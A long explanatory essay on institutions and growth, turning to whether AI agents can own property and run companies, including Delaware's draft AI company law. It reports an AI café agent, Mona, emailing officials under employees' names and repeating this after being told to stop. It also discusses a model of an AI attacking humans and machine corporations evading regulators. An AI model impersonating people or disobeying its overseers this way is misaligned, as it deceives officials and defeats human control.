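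Soldiers on campaign also had worse water and shelter than soldiers in barracks, so they died of disease at higher rates. The rates for the United States and Canada come from soldiers in barracks, while those for poorer countries more often come from soldiers on campaign. This difference would make poorer countries look deadlier even if they were equally healthy.

When Albouy drops the borrowed rates and allows for the different sources, b shrinks to −0.35, with a standard error of 0.22, so it could easily be zero. The method divides by b, so a could be almost anything. In most versions with both corrections, the data can't rule out any value of a.

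Acemoglu and colleagues (2012) replied that Albouy had dropped almost 60 percent of their countries and that his results depended heavily on one he kept, Gambia, with a mortality rate of 1,470 per 1,000 a year. They capped every rate at 250, which a leading nineteenth-century expert considered the maximum for the unhealthiest places, and recovered their result even among the 28 countries he kept. A cap makes sense because a higher death rate would hardly matter to someone already unwilling to move to a place where a quarter of newcomers die each year. They also argued that most campaigns involved more marching than fighting, and that Albouy had misclassified at least ten cases.

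The cap works well for extreme figures like Mali's, but it doesn't justify using Mali's rates for Angola. The 28-country result also depends on how one treats Gambia, so it is too fragile to give a reliable value for a. The records do support the rougher claim that West Africa was far deadlier for Europeans than New Zealand and attracted far fewer settlers.

In another comment on *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Auer (2007) kept the historical death rates but corrected for errors in them with a geographic model of disease. However, geography may affect income in other ways, and Acemoglu and colleagues had used soldiers' deaths partly to avoid that problem.

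The Nobel Prize revived the dispute but added little evidence. Three days after the announcement, *Controversy over recently honored claims* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, passed on a colleague's doubts about the data, the weak instrument and selection bias. The blogger had not examined the case himself, and the doubts about the data and the instrument were originally Albouy's.

### Did settlers bring laws or schooling?

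Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues (2004) argue in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* that settler colonies may have become rich because Europeans brought their education and know-how, rather than good government. If so, researchers who use settler mortality to estimate the effect of institutions would attribute the effects of schooling to institutions, even with perfect death records. In the paper's data, settler mortality is more closely related to schooling than to institutions.

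They also doubt that the safety score measures institutions. The ten countries rated safest in 1984 included Singapore and the Soviet Union. Iran's score rose from 1 in 1982 to 9 in 1997 without any obvious new limits on its rulers. The score reflected how governments had recently behaved, and a dictator who has respected property may stop doing so.

Their favorite example is Korea. Between the end of the Korean War and 1980, both halves of the country were dictatorships. From 1950 to 1980, the South averaged 2.16 and the North 1.71 on a seven-point scale of limits on the ruler's power. Yet by 1980 income per person was $1,589 in the South and $768 in the North. South Korea became a democracy later, after it had grown much richer.

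Acemoglu and colleagues also cite North and South Korea, as obvious proof that institutions matter. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an institution. If it is any rule that sets people's incentives, private property in South Korea counts, even though a dictator chose to allow it. Glaeser and colleagues count only lasting limits on the ruler. South Korea is good evidence against the narrower claim that such limits must come before growth.

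Glaeser and colleagues found a similar pattern elsewhere. Limits on rulers at the start of a decade did not predict growth over that decade, except in the 1980s, while schooling at the start predicted it strongly. Countries with better average institutions from 1960 to 2000 did grow faster, but this doesn't show that institutions caused the growth, because a country that first gets rich and then improves its government will also have a good average.

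Acemoglu, Gallego and Robinson responded in *Institutions, Human Capital, and Development* (2014) by using the past activity of Protestant missionaries to predict schooling. They found that institutions still had a large effect, while schooling had a more modest one. Their estimates again use settler mortality, so Albouy's criticism also applies to them.

### One institution at a time

Countries differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of institutions, so Melissa Dell compared neighboring districts in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010). From 1573 to 1812, Spanish rulers forced more than 200 communities to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell studied places just inside and just outside the boundary, where the land and the people had been similar. Households inside now consume about 25 percent less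 than those outside, and more of their children are stunted.

She argues that the Spanish kept large landowners out of the forced-labor districts because they would have competed with the mines for workers. Elsewhere, landowners with secure titles got roads built, and farmers near a road could sell their crops. This is strong evidence that a bad institution can do harm long after it ends. It is less informative about takeoffs, since both sides of the boundary remained poor by the standards of industrial countries.

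Germany offers a test closer to industrialization. After 1792, French armies occupied parts of the country, abolished guilds and feudal privileges, and introduced equality before the law. In *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (2011), Acemoglu, Cantoni, Johnson and Robinson found that towns in these areas grew faster than towns elsewhere, mainly after 1850. They argue that the reforms broke the power of groups that would have resisted industry, which helped these areas grow once industrial technology arrived.

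Kopsidis and Bromley (2016) argue that the study misdates important reforms and credits the French with changes that German governments were gradually making themselves. If the dates are wrong, the comparison between reformed and unreformed places is much weaker evidence that the reforms caused growth. The half-century delay also leaves room for other causes, such as Ruhr coal.

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson, follows 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic during a slump, so a simple comparison of before and after would partly measure the recovery. The paper adjusts for this and finds that democracy raises income per person by about 20 percent over 25 years. That is about 0.7 percent a year, which is valuable for a country but small compared with the difference between growth modes.

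Some institutions also seem easier to do without than others. *Unbundling Institutions* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2005) compared protection from rulers with the enforcement of private contracts, and found that weak contract enforcement seems to change only the form that finance takes. The paper suggests that people can adjust the terms of a deal when courts are bad, but have more trouble protecting themselves from a government that seizes property. It also uses the disputed mortality figures, though its explanation fits the Chinese merchants who enforced contracts through their clans.

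### Rules that England already had

Gregory Clark, who found no sign that 1688 made property safer, makes the more basic objection in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that by 1200 England already had all the institutions the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund now recommend for growth. He argues that medieval people had more to gain from work and investment than people do today. If good incentives were enough, England should have taken off centuries earlier, and high taxes should have ruined modern northern Europe.

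The point about northern Europe is hard to answer for anyone who thinks growth depends mainly on the share of their income that people keep. The claim about 1200 is less convincing, because many English villagers were still serfs, who could not freely leave their lord's manor. The security of the lord's property gave these serfs little reason to invest. Clark's own explanation, that thousands of years of settled farming changed people's culture and perhaps their genes, is much more speculative than his criticism.

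In *Institutions Matter, But Not as Much as Neo-institutionalists Believe*, McCloskey (2021) accepts that growth needs reasonably good institutions, as life needs oxygen. But English law on property and contracts was well established before Edward I became king in 1272, and she thinks institutions changed little until the 1830s, when growth was already under way. Institutions that had been in place for five centuries can't explain why growth began when it did.

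She also applies her argument about size to enclosure, which raised English national income by about 2 percent. Incomes have risen by about 3,000 percent since 1776, so she concludes that explaining the rise would take 1,500 such improvements. Her calculation adds the gains together, but real gains compound, so about 173 improvements of 2 percent each would be enough, which is still far more than anyone has identified.

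The history of an early knitting machine supports her argument about timing. William Lee finished the machine in 1589. In *Why Nations Fail*, Acemoglu and Robinson write that Elizabeth I refused him a patent because the machine would put her subjects out of work, and they treat this as typical of England before 1688. The blog Merchants and Mechanics, in a critique of the book, points out that no document supports the story about the queen's reasons. London already had 400 to 500 of the machines by 1644, and England had 14,000 by 1750.

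The timing shows that old institutions did not trigger the takeoff, but they could still have been necessary for it. Some rules also changed at about the right time. Parliament began to meet every year after 1688 and could rearrange property rights far more often. McCloskey credits the freedom to experiment instead, but that freedom also depends partly on law, so she disagrees with the institutional economists less than it seems.

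### Substitutes and combinations

In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), Gerschenkron argued that countries that industrialized after Britain often lacked what Britain had started with and found substitutes for it. British manufacturers could grow on their own profits. German firms needed larger sums to start in heavy industry, and large banks supplied money and guidance. In Russia, capital was so scarce and business so dishonest that even banks could not raise enough, so the state taxed the population to pay for railways and factories.

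Later historians have questioned how much the German banks contributed. Latecomers could also buy British machines and hire people who knew how to run them, an advantage Britain lacked. Gerschenkron's cases are therefore better evidence that a country can catch up without the usual institutions than that the first takeoff could have happened without them.

Lipsey (2009), in *Economic growth related to mutually interdependent institutions and technology*, goes further, arguing that no single institution is either necessary or sufficient for lasting growth. A country needs some combination of helpful institutions, and many combinations will do. Suppose a country grows if and only if it has at least three of five helpful institutions, one of which is an independent judiciary, and that each is present in half of all countries, independently of the others. Then 69 percent of the countries with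 an independent judiciary will grow, and so will 31 percent of those without one. Institutions fully determine growth in this example, but someone who studied them one at a time would still find many exceptions.

This could explain why the evidence is mixed. It also makes the theory hard to refute, since a critic would have to find a growing country that lacks every workable combination of institutions, and Lipsey says the list of helpful ones is long.

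Lipsey thinks technology and institutions keep changing each other. The heavy plough of medieval Europe needed a large team of animals that was difficult to turn, so villages divided their fields into long strips. Farmers then had to agree when to plough, plant and harvest, which changed how villages governed themselves. In Japan after the Second World War, government policy influenced technology. The government barred American carmakers from producing there, and the home market was too small for the many Japanese firms to use American methods efficiently. Toyota and others spent two decades developing a system that worked at a smaller scale, and it later spread around the world.

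*Extractive institutions and the takeoff to long-run growth* (Prettner and Stojanovikj, 2026) models a ruling elite that can take part of everything the economy produces or take resources meant for research. Taking output discourages people from starting firms, which delays the takeoff but doesn't lower growth in the long run. Taking research resources lowers growth permanently but doesn't delay the takeoff, because firms do no research before it begins. The elite prefers to take from research because fewer people notice. Prettner and Stojanovikj fitted the model to American data from 1650 to 2022, but the difference between the two effects comes from the model's assumptions, and they did not test it on countries with different rulers.

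### What each answer would mean for AI

If Clark and McCloskey are right, secure property and enforceable contracts are background conditions that Britain and the United States met long ago. These institutions would not delay AI there, and improving them further would add little. They could still affect where AI production takes place. A country whose government often seizes factories will have trouble attracting data centers, even if its people can use AI models as easily as anyone else.

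Gerschenkron's cases suggest that AI developers could replace some missing institutions. A company that doesn't trust the local courts can ask customers to pay in advance. But its only protection against a government that might take its data center is to build somewhere else. The first country with an AI-driven takeoff would also have to find its substitutes without an example to follow.

Glaeser and colleagues argue that better government is largely a by-product of growth, so a takeoff would not have to wait for it. After 1950, war-torn South Korea spent about thirty years under dictators before its government began to change. If reform took as long in an economy growing 30 percent a year, output would multiply by about 2,600 in the meantime, and people would live under rules written for a much smaller economy. But reform could come much sooner if it depends on income or education rather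 than the number of years.

Institutions are most likely to set the pace of growth when they let an established group keep out a new technology, as German guilds could. A law that lets only a human approve a diagnosis or a building plan could have a similar effect, even if it improves safety. The German evidence suggests that removing such a rule may bring no visible benefit until the technology is ready, so it is hard to tell beforehand which rules matter most. In Prettner and Stojanovikj's model, interference with research can't delay the takeoff, because firms have not yet begun research. But AI companies already do a lot of research, so a government that diverted their chips or researchers could delay an AI takeoff as well as slow the growth that followed.

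## Can an AI agent own property, make contracts and run a company?

Only legal persons can own property or make contracts, and an AI agent is not one. Legal persons are either natural persons, meaning human beings, or juristic persons, such as companies and charities. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, note that the idea of a juristic person is traditionally credited to Pope Innocent IV. In about 1250 he described monasteries as fictional persons that could hold some rights although they had no souls. Legal capacity therefore doesn't require a body or a mind, and a legislature could give it to an AI agent.

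An AI agent can do a lot of business without legal capacity. When an office manager orders paper for work, the employer owns the paper and owes the money. Software can act for a company in much the same way, and this requires far less new law than making the software a legal person.

### How software makes contracts now

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, lets two programs form a contract even if no human knows about it at the time. The contract binds the people or companies that use the programs.

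A Singapore case tested this principle after a 2017 fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine left a trading firm's program without market prices. The program fell back on a preset price and sold one cryptocurrency for about 250 times its market value. Quoine reversed the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the contracts were valid. To decide whether the trading firm had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges asked what its programmer had known when he wrote the program. They could do so because the program always responded to the same inputs in the same way. If an AI agent sets its own prices, a court can learn much less from what its programmer knew.

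Companies have had little success in blaming their software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. California went further in January 2026, when it barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm on its own (Markovic, 2026, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*).

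These rules work when the victim can find out whose agent caused the harm. Blycha and colleagues point out that today's technical standards can prove an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. The problem gets worse when agents from several companies work together.

### A company without members

Some lawyers think AI agents can already get most of what legal capacity offers by running a company that nobody owns. The law professor Shawn Bayern described the method in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). It uses a limited liability company (LLC) because American law lets an LLC's owners (its "members") write most of its rules themselves. Somebody forms an LLC, signs an operating agreement that commits it to follow a program's decisions, gives the company some money, and then resigns as its only member.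 The company can still own property and make contracts, and the program now makes all its decisions.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that this could work but found it alarming, since criminals could use a company that had no people to punish. He doubted that governments would stop it, because states and countries compete for company registration fees. Yampolskiy also thought, in *Human Indignity* (2018), that existing company law could give AI agents legal personhood, and he warned of "malevolent" corporations. Daniel Gervais and John Nay brought the argument to a wider audience in *Science* in 2023.

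An LLC normally has to close if it has no members. Under the model law that many states follow, this happens after 90 days. Bayern reads the rule as a default that the operating agreement can override. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied in 2018 that courts would not read the statutes that way, because legislators never meant to create companies without people. Nay now puts the claim cautiously, writing with Delaware's Secretary of State that nothing in several states' laws "clearly prevents" an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*). A judge could still decide otherwise, so a bank would be taking a risk by lending to such a company.

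### How Britain got the modern company

Business corporations were also once hard to create. In 1720, shortly before the South Sea crash, Parliament passed the Bubble Act, which forbade businesses to act as corporations or issue transferable shares without authority from the Crown or Parliament. Parliament repealed the Act in 1825. From 1844 founders could create a company by registering it. Limited liability, which means owners can lose no more than they invested, became generally available in 1855.

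Parliament was cautious at first. Under the 1855 law, a limited company needed at least 25 shareholders who had paid at least a fifth of the value of their shares. It also had to put the word "Limited" in its name, so that anyone dealing with it would know the owners would not cover its debts. A year later Parliament cut the minimum to seven shareholders and dropped the payment requirement.

These reforms came too late to start the Industrial Revolution. Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill more than seventy years before the 1844 act. Most manufacturers ran partnerships, which suited small factories. Some larger businesses, such as insurers, were companies that the law did not recognize, so they had trustees hold their property. Insurers' policies also stated that customers could claim only against the company's funds. This term limited the owners' liability to customers, but not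 to strangers the business had injured. Canal and railway companies, which needed far more investors, each got their own act of Parliament.

All this took money and time, and suing an unincorporated company could mean naming every partner. Growth might have been somewhat faster if Parliament had allowed registration in 1750. But the takeoff began without it, which is some evidence that new economic actors don't need their own legal form before growth can speed up.

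### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

The most detailed plan for a company run by AI comes from Delaware. Nearly 2.3 million businesses, including more than two thirds of the Fortune 500, have their legal home there (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). In July 2025 Governor Matt Meyer signed a resolution to develop a test program for AI agents. In June 2026 a committee produced a draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), which would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC.

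An AIC would have exactly one member, either a human or an ordinary Delaware business. During the test only businesses could apply, so an individual would have to set one up first. The member appoints an AI agent as manager, and the agent runs the company without routine human supervision. If the company loses its agent, the member must appoint a new one within 30 days and run the company until the new agent takes over. The draft also blocks Bayern's route, because an AIC without a member must close and its operating agreement can't change that.

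The agent could buy and sell property and sign contracts for any purpose the company had registered. According to Spotlight Delaware, the bill's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, said an AI might even file lawsuits. The June draft doesn't allow this. Only the member may sue to enforce the company's rights, so an agent that was owed money would have to ask its owner to sue.

Liability is the most disputed part. The member normally would not have to pay for what the AIC did if the company had enough capital at the time. To meet that test, its assets would have to exceed its debts plus a minimum amount, which the Secretary of State would set and the company would have to hold in cash or something similar. The member would lose this protection by using the company for fraud or willful lawbreaking, or by letting it do business that the member should have known was outside its stated purpose.

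Suppose the minimum is $100,000, an AIC holds $150,000, and its agent causes $1 million of damage. If the member can lose only what is already in the company, the victims share $150,000. But another clause requires the member to add money whenever capital falls short, and lets creditors enforce this duty. Read literally, that clause would make the member owe about $950,000 more, leaving almost no limited liability. A further clause protects the member from paying the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise," so a court would have to decide which clause prevails.

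The draft is clearer about intent. It presumes that an agent meant to do what it did and to cause any consequences that a sensible person would have foreseen. It also treats the company as knowing whatever its agent can work out from its training. A victim would therefore not have to prove what the agent actually intended or knew.

The remaining rules mostly concern the test program.

| Subject | Rule in the June 2026 draft |
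|---|---|
| Admission | A committee with ten voting members, including the Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice, decides within 30 days, or longer if it extends the deadline. Applicants can't appeal. |
| Exemptions | The committee can waive state rules for an applicant, but only if the agency in charge of each rule agrees. |
| Records | The agent must document every action in a signed record. The owner keeps the business records for at least two years after the test. |
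| Disclosure | Before doing business, the AIC must identify its owner and explain that the state does not endorse it, when the test ends and how to complain. |
| Suspension | The Secretary of State can suspend a test and order the company to close at once. Appeals go to the committee, not to a court. |
| Excluded business | Banking |
| Expiry | Each test lasts up to 24 months and the program 30. The act expires after 36 months unless legislators extend it. |

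The draft lets an AIC test its business only with a "counterparty," which it defines as an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. Read literally, this would let an AI-run shop sell to a restaurant but not to an individual customer, which could make the test much narrower than its supporters expect. The exclusion may be a drafting mistake, because other clauses mention consumer complaints.

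According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Meyer on October 26 for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation limiting state AI initiatives. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the liability shield too generous. As of mid-November nobody had introduced the bill, and its supporters expected to do so in 2027.

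Delaware also has a financial reason to go ahead. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. At the $1,000 annual tax in the draft, 20,000 AICs would add about one percent to those receipts, so the new companies would matter to the budget only if they became very common.

Other governments disagree about AI personhood. In June Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in the Financial Times, though he conceded that letting AI systems use their own judgment in unpredictable settings carries "real risks." At least four American states, including Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, have laws against AI personhood. Markovic points out that such a ban may not affect an ordinary company run by software. Voters seem to prefer the bans. In a June 2026 poll in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too*, 77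 percent of registered voters said that AI should always remain a tool under human control, and 11 percent said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

### Why give AI agents legal capacity?

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that companies will let agents trade whether or not the law is ready, and that a registered company gives victims somebody to sue. They expect the business to move abroad or onto anonymous networks if American states refuse. Both have an interest in the plan, since Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing it and Patibanda-Sanchez's office would run it. Their point about having somebody to sue is still a good one.

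It is hard to tell which AI agent did something, because one model may run as thousands of copies, which start other agents and then disappear. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an "A-corp," a company that humans own and any collection of AI systems can run. The victim of a bad trade wouldn't need to know which copy made it, because the trade would belong to the company, which has a human owner.

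People trade with strangers partly because courts can find and punish those who cheat. A company has to register and name somebody who will accept legal papers, but an AI agent could vanish after taking a payment. In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the economist Andrew Koh therefore consider giving agents a lasting identity and requiring them to register, perhaps with assets of their own that a court could seize. Registration alone would solve much of this problem without making the agent a legal person, just as a number plate makes a car traceable to its owner.

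Salib and Goldstein (2026) go further and argue that letting AI systems themselves make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them would make humans safer. In their model, humans and a powerful AI with different goals are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer peace to a costly conflict, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Under present law the AI gets little from peace, since its owner can take whatever it earns and switch it off.

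The prospect of trade could give an AI a reason not to attack, just as the prospect of future loans gave a secure king a reason to repay his debts. Suppose attacking would bring the AI a one-time gain of 10, while peaceful trade would bring it 1 a year starting next year. If it values each year's gain at 95 percent of the previous year's, future trade is worth 19 today, so it prefers peace. If it cannot own property or make contracts, it has no future trade to lose, so it attacks.

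The argument depends heavily on those numbers. If the AI could gain 30 by attacking, trade worth 19 would not stop it, and the most capable systems would have the most to gain from attacking. The argument also requires the AI to believe that a government won't repeal its rights once they become inconvenient, which is the credible commitment problem again. Delaware's AIC would not give an AI this incentive to keep the peace, because the AIC's profits belong to a human or a company.

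Salib and Goldstein have also argued that these rights would speed up growth, since free workers have a reason to find the jobs where they are most useful and forced workers don't. The comparison may not suit AI, because slaves worked against their wishes for someone else's benefit, whereas developers train models to want to do the task. A wage adds nothing if that training works well. If it doesn't, paying the AI might help, but its owner would also have a bigger problem than low productivity, because the AI wouldn't want what it was trained to want.

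### Companies with nobody to send to prison

Hoel and Aguirre worry about "machine corporations", companies run by software with no human in control. The harshest penalties such a company can face are fines and closure. Suppose breaking a rule earns $1 million, regulators catch one offender in five, and the fine is $3 million. The expected fine is only $600,000, so a company that only maximizes profit breaks the rule. If human managers would also go to prison when caught, and would pay $4 million to avoid it, their expected cost is $1.4 million, and they obey. Executives seldom go to prison for what their companies do, so the real difference is probably smaller.

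Closing the company may not work either, because dissolving it doesn't delete the software that ran it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI-run corporations already have an off-switch because governments can dissolve the companies they create. But Markovic describes a scenario from Hoel and Aguirre's paper in which thousands of machine corporations register in the Marshall Islands and do business in America and Europe. When regulators act against one, the others file court challenges, take over its assets and register replacements. Human criminals already use shell companies this way, but they have to pay lawyers and keep track of everything themselves.

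A subtler danger is that an owner can split a business into many companies before any harm occurs. The economist Claudio Zucca analyzes this in a paper whose abstract appears in Solum's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). An owner with $1 million could put it all into one AI company or create 100 of them with $10,000 each. If one agent then does $500,000 of damage, the single company can pay in full, but one of the small companies can pay only 2 percent. New York taxi owners used to do something similar by putting one or two cabs in each company. Every extra company needed paperwork, though, whereas an AI can set one up and run it at almost no cost.

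Insurance would normally help, because companies rarely all have accidents in the same year. AI companies may be different if many of them run on the same model. Imagine 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of causing $1 million of harm. If their accidents are independent, there will be about ten a year, and a fund of $20 million will cover the harm in nearly every year. If the companies instead share one defect that has a 1 percent chance of appearing each year, most years will have no accidents, but when the defect appears, all 1,000 companies will have accidents at once and cause $1 billion of harm. The average yearly cost is $10 million in both cases, but the fund would cover only 2 percent of the harm from the shared defect.

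Even strict capital rules might not prevent this. Insurance regulators often require enough capital to survive 99.5 percent of years. A shared failure expected once in 250 years falls outside that standard, so a developer that made it less likely might not save any money. Zucca proposes combining liability across all the companies that one owner controls and making developers pay for defects in their models. He thinks limited liability for AI companies could still work with those rules. Delaware's committee could turn down an applicant who wanted 100 tiny companies, but the draft doesn't combine their liabilities or make the developer of a defective model responsible.

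There is also a risk that limited commercial rights lead to broader ones. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that the US Supreme Court extended free speech protection for corporations in 2010 and gave privately held ones religious freedom in 2014. If legislators created a company form for AI, judges might later allow such companies to spend money on elections. However, the companies that won those cases had human owners, and a court might treat a company without any differently.

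Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human with real control and responsibility, and a national register that links each agent to a human supervisor. They admit they don't know how to stop people from renting themselves out as the responsible human. Their register would serve much the same purpose as Hadfield and Koh's, so people who disagree about AI rights could agree on it. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that if an autonomous vehicle were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. The register would also avoid this problem.

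### Whether a takeoff depends on it

An AI-driven takeoff probably doesn't need AI agents with legal capacity. Human-owned companies can already buy the chips, sign the leases and take the profits while agents do the work. An AI agent has managed a shop in San Francisco since April 2026 without any new kind of company. Ordinary companies also give their owners limited liability. An AIC mainly adds certainty that the arrangement is legal and some extra protection for the owner.

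Delaware corporations must still have human directors, and every British company needs at least one. If a director spent ten minutes on each decision and worked 2,000 hours a year, she could approve 12,000 decisions. A company whose agents made a million decisions a year would need 84 such directors. But a board can authorize agents in advance to settle everything below a certain amount. If that covered 99 percent of decisions, one director could handle the remaining 10,000. The company would slow down only if its owners wanted more human review than that, perhaps because they didn't trust the agents or would have to pay for their mistakes, and giving the agents legal capacity would not change either reason.

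Legal capacity would matter more for who ends up owning the economy. Suppose an AI that owned its company reinvested all of its 20 percent yearly return, while human owners of a company with the same return spent a quarter of it. The AI's company would grow by 20 percent a year and the humans' company by 15 percent. If the two started at the same size, the AI's company would be more than twice as large after twenty years. The human owners could keep up by reinvesting everything too, but then they would have no investment income left to live on.

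## How AI production could work around human institutions

Courts, registries and licensing offices work at human speed, so a company whose AI agents work much faster has a reason to minimize its use of these institutions. It could do more work in-house, trade only with partners whose reputation it can check, let software hold payments and enforce contracts, or move to a country with looser rules.

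### Keeping the work inside one company

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that companies exist, even though markets can coordinate work, because using a market is costly. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract, while an employer can tell an employee what to do next. But managers direct work less well as a company grows, so it stops growing when doing one more job in-house costs as much as buying it.

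Suppose that arranging a job with an outsider costs m, and that organizing the nth job inside the company costs kn, because each extra job stretches the managers further. The company does its own work up to

n = m / k

If m is 100 and k is 1, the company does 100 jobs itself. If AI makes management ten times cheaper, it does 1,000. If AI also makes outside deals ten times cheaper, it goes back to 100. We therefore can't use Coase's theory to predict whether AI will make companies larger until we know which cost falls more.

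AI research is well suited to being done within a single company. When one agent writes code and another tests it, they don't need a contract, because the company owns all the work. Buying the research from outsiders would also mean showing them secrets. A company could therefore speed up its own AI research a great deal without any new law.

The company still has to control its agents. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) treats a firm as a system for processing information and points out that both its people and its AI agents may pursue narrow aims of their own.

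This route also works only inside the company, because a laboratory buys chips and electricity from others and sells to customers. A laboratory that makes more of its own supplies often just comes to depend on a different institution. In Memphis, Elon Musk's xAI ran gas turbines to power its data center before it had enough electricity from the grid. It still needed an air permit from the county health department, which approved 15 turbines in July 2025 after opponents had threatened to sue.

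### Agents that run real shops

Several experiments have put an AI agent in charge of a business that deals with outsiders. Anthropic's *Project Vend* had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in the company's office. Claudius charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get one free. Customers talked it into discounts and giveaways, including a tungsten cube, and it did not reliably learn from these mistakes.

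The startup Andon Labs ran that shop with Anthropic. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson said in June 2026 that the vending business was doing so well that he doubted humans could do much better (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). But a machine at the Wall Street Journal had gone bankrupt after reporters persuaded its agent to give away the stock.

In a later, harder test, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). By September only $60,000 was left, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

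Accounts differ on how much Luna managed. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, the agent reported making dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and turning to a human board when its tools broke. But a clerk told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store." One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy until Andon Labs told it to look. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out.

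Brooks (2026) reports in *The barista is human* that Mona, the AI agent of a café in Stockholm, arranged contracts for electricity and internet and obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating.

Mona also sent emails to the alcohol licensing office under an employee's name, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same under another employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Identity checks would slow agents down, but this incident is a good reason to have them.

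The café took in about $4,700 in its first two weeks. Part of that probably came from two unusual deals, in which a customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it. By November most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café earned, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

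Many of the failures came from poor memory. Earlier orders dropped out of the text Mona could process at one time, and it once placed ten orders with the same supplier in 48 hours. Better models may fix this soon, but they would still depend on Andon Labs, which signed the leases and legally employs the staff. These agents used human institutions through a human-owned company more than they worked around them.

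### Reputation when traders can change their names

Merchants often managed without courts by refusing to deal with cheats. The best-known case is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean, whom the economic historian Avner Greif described in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989). A merchant in Egypt might send goods to an agent in Sicily, who could easily lie about the price he got. Greif concluded from the traders' letters that they hired agents from within the group, shared news about them, and all stopped hiring anyone who cheated a member.

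A small calculation shows why it mattered that merchants acted together. Suppose an agent can steal 100 today, and each of ten merchants pays him 5 a year in commissions. If he values each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's, each merchant's future business is worth 45 to him. If only the victim would stop hiring him, he would gain 100 and lose 45, so he steals. If all ten would stop, he would lose 450, so he stays honest.

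Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed Greif's evidence in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital* (2012), arguing that the Maghribis also used courts and formal contracts. Greif replied that courts played only a small part. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, reputation worked partly because merchants could go to court when it failed.

Reputation works less well for software, because an agent can return under a new name. If it needs two years to win back the same business, it loses only about 86 by stealing 100, so it steals. A three-year wait would raise the loss to about 122 and make honesty more profitable again, but every honest newcomer would have to wait too. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick also found that when names are easy to replace, traders have to treat newcomers badly to keep everyone honest.

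Copying further weakens reputation as a safeguard against theft. A human agent can steal only the goods he is handling. A software agent could start 100 copies, use its reputation to steal goods from 100 new customers, and gain 10,000 while losing business worth 450. An owner can also replace or reset the model behind a trusted name, so past conduct under that name may not predict future conduct.

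One advantage of software over the Maghribi traders is that a customer could test a model thousands of times before trusting it, provided that the seller then uses the same model. The simplest solution is to attach the reputation to the agent's owner, who can't start over as easily as the agent can, but that requires a reliable record of who owns which agent.

### Cheaper bargaining

Peyman Shahidi, Gili Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025) that AI agents could greatly lower the cost of searching, negotiating and writing contracts. The title refers to Coase's argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if rights are clear and bargaining is free, people can agree on an efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights at the start. Some regulation exists because bargaining is too expensive, so agents that make bargaining cheaper could replace it.

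Suppose a data center would gain $1 million by running turbines at night, and 500 neighbors would each accept $1,000 to put up with the noise. If each negotiation costs $1,500 in lawyers' time, the total is $1.25 million and there is no deal. If AI agents can handle each negotiation for $10, the total falls to $505,000 and everyone can gain.

But the neighbors can sell their quiet only if they have a legal right to it, so this kind of bargaining depends on property law. Even when negotiating is quick and easy, a neighbor who can block the deal can still demand most of the remaining $495,000.

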